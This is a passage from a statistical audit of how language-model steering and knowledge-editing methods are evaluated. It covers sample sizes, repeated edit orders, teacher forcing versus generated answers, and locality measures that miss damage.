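Most of the designs that pass use AxBench's 500 concepts or all five of Bodin and colleagues' benchmarks. Even these designs may not give a clear result. AxBench can detect modest standardized differences, but researchers now use it to compare methods whose scores differ by a few hundredths of a point.

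### Large effects need few prompts

Steering researchers could reply that a 5-point target is irrelevant to much of their work. When a vector raises the refusal rate from 16% to 56%, about 20 prompts are enough to detect the change with 80% power, even without a benefit from pairing. Three of the five comparisons that pass the gap test fail the design test, but in two of those three the effect is large enough to be convincing without a bigger sample.

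The reply is right about whether a vector works at all. It is less helpful on how well the vector works, because the 95% interval around that 40-point gap in refusals still extends about 12 points on either side. It also doesn't cover rankings. A small test that was adequate for showing that steering has an effect often stays in use after several good methods exist, when the gaps between them are small. The 60 persona questions easily separate an old method from a much better one, but they are a poor basis for ranking two methods that score 96.4 and 95.7.

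The reply also doesn't work for null claims, such as the claim that a vector has virtually no effect on truthfulness, because supporting them requires a test that can detect small effects.

### Multiple choice and free text

Adding more prompts to a test does not fix every problem. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 to be more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept changes to itself, and asked whether it would authorize a switch to a more formal tone. When given two answer options, the steered model chose "Yes, I authorize this change." When the researchers asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

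Even a million multiple-choice questions would not show what the model does in conversation, though they would measure the effect on multiple-choice answers almost perfectly. The main text gives only this single exchange as an example, which shows that the two formats can disagree but not how often. The exchange is consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that some vectors worked partly by favoring an answer label, which can't help in free text.

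*Genesis Steering* provides broader but less direct evidence. Bodin and colleagues built one refusal vector from the activations at the answer letter in multiple-choice pairs, in the style of Panickssery and colleagues. In free text on Tülu, its steerability was 0.17, about the same as the random direction's 0.18. Averaging activations over the whole answer in the same pairs gave a vector that reached 0.46, and vectors from the seven ordinary safety datasets reached 0.73 to 0.99. Bodin and colleagues didn't test the letter-based vector on multiple-choice questions for this model, so it may have been a poor vector in any format.

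A single free-text answer can hide most of a steering vector's effect, but sampling more answers can reveal it. In another example from Pres and colleagues, a vector for short-sightedness seemed to fail because the model said it would wait a year for a better car. However, "latter", which led to waiting, and "immediate" each had a 39% chance of being the next word, and most of the other likely words were also short-sighted, so repeated sampling would have revealed the effect.

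The remedy that Pres and colleagues propose is only partly a free-text test, because it measures the probability the steered model assigns to sentences that GPT-4 wrote. They acknowledge that Llama 2 might never write such sentences itself. A team that wants to keep using multiple-choice tests could run both formats on a few dozen behaviors and check how well the effect in one predicts the effect in the other.

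## How well published editing comparisons were powered

Editing papers often test hundreds or thousands of facts, far more than most steering papers do, so sampling error is usually a smaller problem. The larger problems are that all the edits may go into a single model, and that the usual scores can be misleading.

### The three usual measures

For each fact to be changed, an editing benchmark provides prompts for the three usual measures: success on the edited prompt, generality on paraphrases, and locality on unrelated prompts.

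Papers define a successful edit differently. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* requires the new answer to be the model's most probable output. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule, common for the benchmark CounterFact, which only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. If an edit is meant to move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, a model that answers "Rome" still passes if it gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle". On prompts whose answers should stay the same, the rule is reversed, and the correct answer must be more probable than the edit's new one.

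Under this looser rule, a ruined model still scores about 50%, as guessing would. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, made 20,877 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, a method that spreads edits over several layers. The final model scored 51% on edited prompts and 49% on unrelated ones. After a similar number of edits on ZsRE, a benchmark that requires the right answer to be the top prediction, success was 1%.

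### The edit as the unit of analysis

An edit that fails on one paraphrase will probably fail on others, so prompts about the same edit are not independent. Yang, Fu and colleagues therefore average within each edit first. If $Q_i$ is the set of paraphrases for edit $i$, and $g_i(q)$ is 1 when the edit succeeds on paraphrase $q$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{generality} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{q \in Q_i} g_i(q)$$

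The standard error should come from the variation among the $n$ edit averages. If each edit has ten unrelated prompts with an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and an analysis that counts every prompt as a separate item gives a standard error about half the correct size.

If two editing methods each succeed on about 90% of facts and their scores have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the paired difference is $2 \times 0.09 \times 0.7 = 0.126$. The minimum detectable effect is 9.9 points with 100 edits and 3.1 points with 1,000. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 400 edits.

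### Why a long sequence of edits counts as one run

This calculation is right when each edit starts from a fresh copy of the original model. In sequential editing, researchers apply each edit on top of the earlier ones and test the final model on all of them. Later edits can overwrite earlier ones, and the damage accumulates. A sequence of a thousand edits therefore provides only one observation of how much damage such a sequence does, even though it provides a thousand observations of individual facts.

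Runs play the same role here as behaviors do in a steering test. With $r$ runs, each using $n$ new edits in a new order,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average gap}) = \frac{R}{r} + \frac{S}{rn}$$

where $R$ is the variance of the true gap between runs and $S$ is the variance of the paired difference between edits within a run. Suppose the true gap has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs. The minimum detectable effect with one run of 1,000 edits is then about 9 points, not 3.1, and using 10,000 edits lowers it only to 8.5. Ten runs of 1,000 edits bring it down to about 3 points. A team with only one run also can't estimate $R$, so its standard error will leave this variation out.

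Rerunning the same sequence of edits doesn't help if the method is deterministic. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, points out that MEMIT and a newer method, AlphaEdit, return identical results for every random seed unless the order of the edits changes. Identical results make the methods look perfectly reproducible, but these reruns provide no information about how much the results would vary.

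Anand applied the same 1,000 edits in three different orders and measured how much worse the edited model became at relying on retrieved documents only when it should. For a fine-tuning method on Mistral 7B, the error measure rose by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the mean increase extends from about −0.03 to 0.22. All three increases were more than ten times the largest increase from random changes to the weights, so the harm is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. For MEMIT on Qwen2.5 7B, two orders gave nearly the same result.

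Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested more extreme orders by sorting edits by difficulty, measured by how large a change MEMIT had to write into the original model. Their score combines the three usual measures:

| Method and number of edits | Default order | Easiest first | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, 300 edits | 85.9 | 84.9 | 51.5 |
| AlphaEdit, 1,500 edits | 81.8 | 82.8 | 54.7 |
| AlphaEdit, 4,000 edits | 52.9 | 50.3 | 50.8 |

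Random orders would probably differ much less. Still, the last two rows suggest that order can determine when a model collapses, so a comparison at a single point in the sequence may depend heavily on the order.

The best example of repeated runs comes from *FisherEdit*, a method that limits how much edits change the weights that matter most for the model's other predictions. Yang, Fu and colleagues first compared it with AlphaEdit in one run of 975 CounterFact edits on Llama 3 8B. They then repeated the comparison with the edits in three random orders, using the same three orders for both methods.

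| Measure | FisherEdit's lead in the first run | Average lead in three reshuffled runs |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompts | 0.11 points | 0.10 points |
| Paraphrases | 0.77 points | 2.51 points |
| Unrelated prompts | 2.43 points | 0.16 points |
| Average of the three | 1.10 points | 0.93 points |

The paper describes the repeated runs as matching the first one. The overall average did match, but the method's lead on unrelated prompts almost disappeared and its lead on paraphrases tripled. Someone who saw only the first run would have misunderstood what the method improves.

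Matching the orders greatly increased the power of the comparison. FisherEdit's overall lead was between 0.76 and 1.03 points in every run, so the average lead was about 11 standard errors. In an unpaired analysis of the same scores, it is only 4. For paraphrases, the published standard deviations imply that detecting a 1-point gap without pairing would take about ten runs of each method.

All three runs used the same 975 facts, so their spread doesn't show how much the result depends on which facts the benchmark contains. *SAKE* (2025), a benchmark for models that process audio, has ten separate sequences with different edits, but each sequence is only ten edits long, too short to reveal damage that appears after hundreds.

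### Ten comparisons

This audit uses the steering audit's design test (80% power to detect a 5-point gap) and gap test (a reported gap above 2.8 standard errors). The 5-point target also applies when an edit's score is an average over several prompts. Both tests treat only the edits as a sample, so a "yes" for sequential or batch editing applies to the particular edited models, not to the methods in general.

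The ten comparisons come from five papers. Some of these came from a search for repeated runs, so repeated runs are probably less common in the field than in this sample.

The table includes two older methods, ROME and MEMIT. Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit a model so that it placed the Space Needle in Paris, and MEMIT extended the method to many edits at once. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) retested the two side by side in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, using a corrected version of ROME. The table also includes two newer methods, NAS and GLIME. NAS, from Liu, Zhu and colleagues, fixes the length of the vector that the edited weights should produce for each new fact. GLIME, from Jung, Son and Lim's *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), retrains on earlier edits as it adds new ones.

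| Comparison | Edits | Runs | Gap | Uncertainty given with the gap | Passes design test | Gap in standard errors | Passes gap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025: ROME or MEMIT (history), realistic test, Llama 2 | 12,715 | separate edits | 3.3 points | none | yes | at least 5.3 | yes |
| Same methods in sequence, usual test | 1,000 | 1 | 5.7 points | none | yes | at least 4.6 | yes |
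| Same methods in sequence, realistic test | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 points | none | yes | 0.6 to 1.0 | no |
| Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026: FisherEdit or AlphaEdit, unrelated prompts | 975 | 1 | 2.4 points | none | cannot be determined | at least 1.2 | cannot be determined |
| Same methods, paraphrases | 975 | 3 orders | 2.5 points | standard deviations over runs, p-value | yes | at least 2.0 | cannot be determined |
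| Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026: AlphaEdit with or without NAS, edited prompts | 1,000 | separate edits | 1.0 point | none | yes | 1.8 to 3.2 | cannot be determined |
| Same methods in sequence, biographical facts | 306 | 1 | 9.7 points | none | cannot be determined | at least 2.6 | cannot be determined |
| Jung and colleagues, 2026: GLIME or AlphaEdit, ZsRE, Qwen2.5, generated answers | 743 | 1 | 6.3 points | none | cannot be determined | 2.5 to 7.1 | cannot be determined |
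| Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*: MEMIT or AlphaEdit, usual locality measure | 2,000 in one batch | 1 | 0.5 points | none | yes | at least 0.5 | cannot be determined |
| Same methods, new locality measure | 2,000 in one batch | 1 | 5.6 points | none | yes | at least 4.0 | yes |

Seven editing comparisons pass the design test, three are undetermined, and none clearly fails. By comparison, eight of the 15 steering comparisons failed. The three undetermined designs would pass if the methods' scores were correlated strongly enough. For FisherEdit on unrelated prompts, a correlation of about 0.2 would be enough, which is quite likely for two methods that make the same edits to the same model.

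Only three comparisons pass the gap test. Six are undetermined, mostly because the papers, like those on steering, don't report the standard error of the paired difference. For AlphaEdit with and without NAS, we could determine the result if we knew how many of the 1,000 edits succeeded with only one of the two. The 1-point gap passes if adding NAS made ten failed edits succeed and no successful edits fail, but not if it made 20 succeed and ten fail.

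FisherEdit's lead on paraphrases is 4.2 standard errors if the sample is the three repeated runs, but may be as low as 2.0 if it is the 975 edits. The evidence is therefore good that FisherEdit would lead again on the same facts in another order, but weaker that it would lead on other facts.

### Mirage: precise scores from an unrealistic test

In the second and third rows of the table, ROME and MEMIT edited the same model with the same 1,000 facts. In the usual test, ROME scored 11.4% and MEMIT 5.7%, a statistically clear difference. In a more realistic test, ROME got one answer in 1,000 right and MEMIT got two.

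Yang, Sun and colleagues designed the realistic test to check whether editing can correct a model's mistakes. Their benchmark, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three public question-answering datasets. They tested six editing methods on three models, using only the questions that the unedited model got wrong, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 per model. They also used 10,000 edits from each of ZsRE and CounterFact.

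Four things differed between the two tests:

| | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the question alone | the question with instructions |
| Earlier words of the answer | the correct ones, supplied by the tester | the model's own |
| Where the answer ends | at the length of the correct answer | where the model would normally stop |
| Scoring | share of matching tokens | right or wrong, according to a judge model |

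In teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct earlier words before the model predicts each next one, so an early mistake can't cause later ones. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model has to predict "Conrad" after being given "Wilhelm", even if it would have begun with "Albert".

When each edit started from the original model, average success on QAEdit, the new benchmark, was 96% in the usual test and 39% in the realistic one. Success also fell from 96% to 44% on ZsRE and from 97% to 56% on CounterFact, so QAEdit's difficulty explains little of the drop. With 10,000 edits, a 96% success rate has a 95% interval of only about ±0.4 points, yet it is 40 to 60 points higher than the success rate under realistic conditions.

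The ranking of methods changed too. On Llama 2 and QAEdit, WISE scored 99.8% and ROME 95.5% in the usual test, a gap of more than 20 standard errors. In the realistic test, WISE scored 21.6% and ROME 58.5%.

Yang, Sun and colleagues tested each difference separately on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama 3. Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score from 93% to 85% and WISE's from 84% to 59% when prompts included instructions, but most methods lost only a few points when prompts contained the question alone. Letting answers run to their natural end usually lowered scores more. ROME's score fell from 78% to 56% with instructions and from 95% to 48% without them.

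One edited model gave the target answer "April 1st" and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Cutting the answer short hides this error. However, some of the longer answers only repeated the correct name, which many users would mind less than a false statement. The realistic score therefore partly measures whether the model stops after answering.

In sequences of 1,000 edits, a fine-tuning method averaged 40.5% on QAEdit in the realistic test. The paper reports an average of 9.3% for the other methods, but its table shows that this figure includes the fine-tuning method. Without that method, the average is about 3%.

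Jung and colleagues later reported both teacher-forced and generated scores for Qwen2.5 on the edited prompts of MQuAKE, a benchmark for reasoning with edited facts. With teacher forcing, AlphaEdit scored 98.6% and GLIME 95.8%. When the models generated their own answers, AlphaEdit scored 20.1% and GLIME 77.2%. Teacher forcing may not explain the whole reversal, because the generated answers also used a different prompt format.

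### Locality scores that barely respond to damage

Locality has a similar problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe, as an example, an edit that moves a person from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The usual CounterFact check takes someone else who works in Illinois and tests whether the model still gives Illinois a higher probability than MIT. The model would pass even if its answer had changed to Stanford.

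Their alternative compares the edited model with the original on each unrelated question. It checks whether the most probable next token is unchanged, or how many of the top five or ten tokens remain.

To test both measures, they made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, which has a setting for how strongly to protect other knowledge. They varied that setting by a factor of 10,000. From the strongest protection to the weakest, the usual locality score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while agreement on the top token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%.

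The choice of measure therefore greatly affects how many edits a comparison needs. If the two models' scores are uncorrelated, detecting the 2.6-point difference takes about 2,400 edits, while detecting the 21.3-point difference takes about 40. A team that uses the usual measure could easily conclude that the protection setting hardly matters.

On ZsRE, the usual locality score rose from 38.5% before editing to 43.4% after editing at the standard setting, even though the top token changed on more than half of the questions. This score compares answers with a fixed key rather than with the model's answers before editing. In a sample of 2,000 questions, the unedited model matched the key only about a third of the time, so the score can't reliably show whether editing preserved the model's knowledge.

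Liu, Xu and colleagues also ranked ten editing methods on both datasets. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.97 for top-token agreement, but only 0.28 and −0.09 for the two usual types of score. The −0.09 is weak evidence because the datasets use different versions of that score. Several methods also had nearly identical results, so small errors could reorder them.

The new measure uses only the first token of the answer, so it can count a harmless change of wording as damage and miss an error later in the sentence. A large drop in agreement shows that the model has changed, but researchers still need to read or score full answers to tell whether it is worse.

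### Damage outside all three measures

Even perfect measures of success, generality and locality would not cover the model's general abilities. Anand made 1,000 sequential edits with five combinations of model and method. In three of them, accuracy on MMLU fell to between 21% and 28%, about the same as guessing, while edit success stayed at 100% and locality looked normal. For one of the three, AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5, Anand had computed some of the background statistics from fewer samples than usual, so the collapse may not occur in every setup.

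A gentler fine-tuning method left Qwen2.5's MMLU score unchanged at 62.75%. All of Anand's MMLU scores are multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests a test of 400 questions. If the scores before and after editing have a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval for the change is about ±3 points, so the result wouldn't pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin.

The same model had clearly become worse at another task, in which Anand gave it retrieved documents, some of them false, about 174 unedited facts. Its error rate rose from 22% to 34% among the quarter of decisions in which it was most confident.
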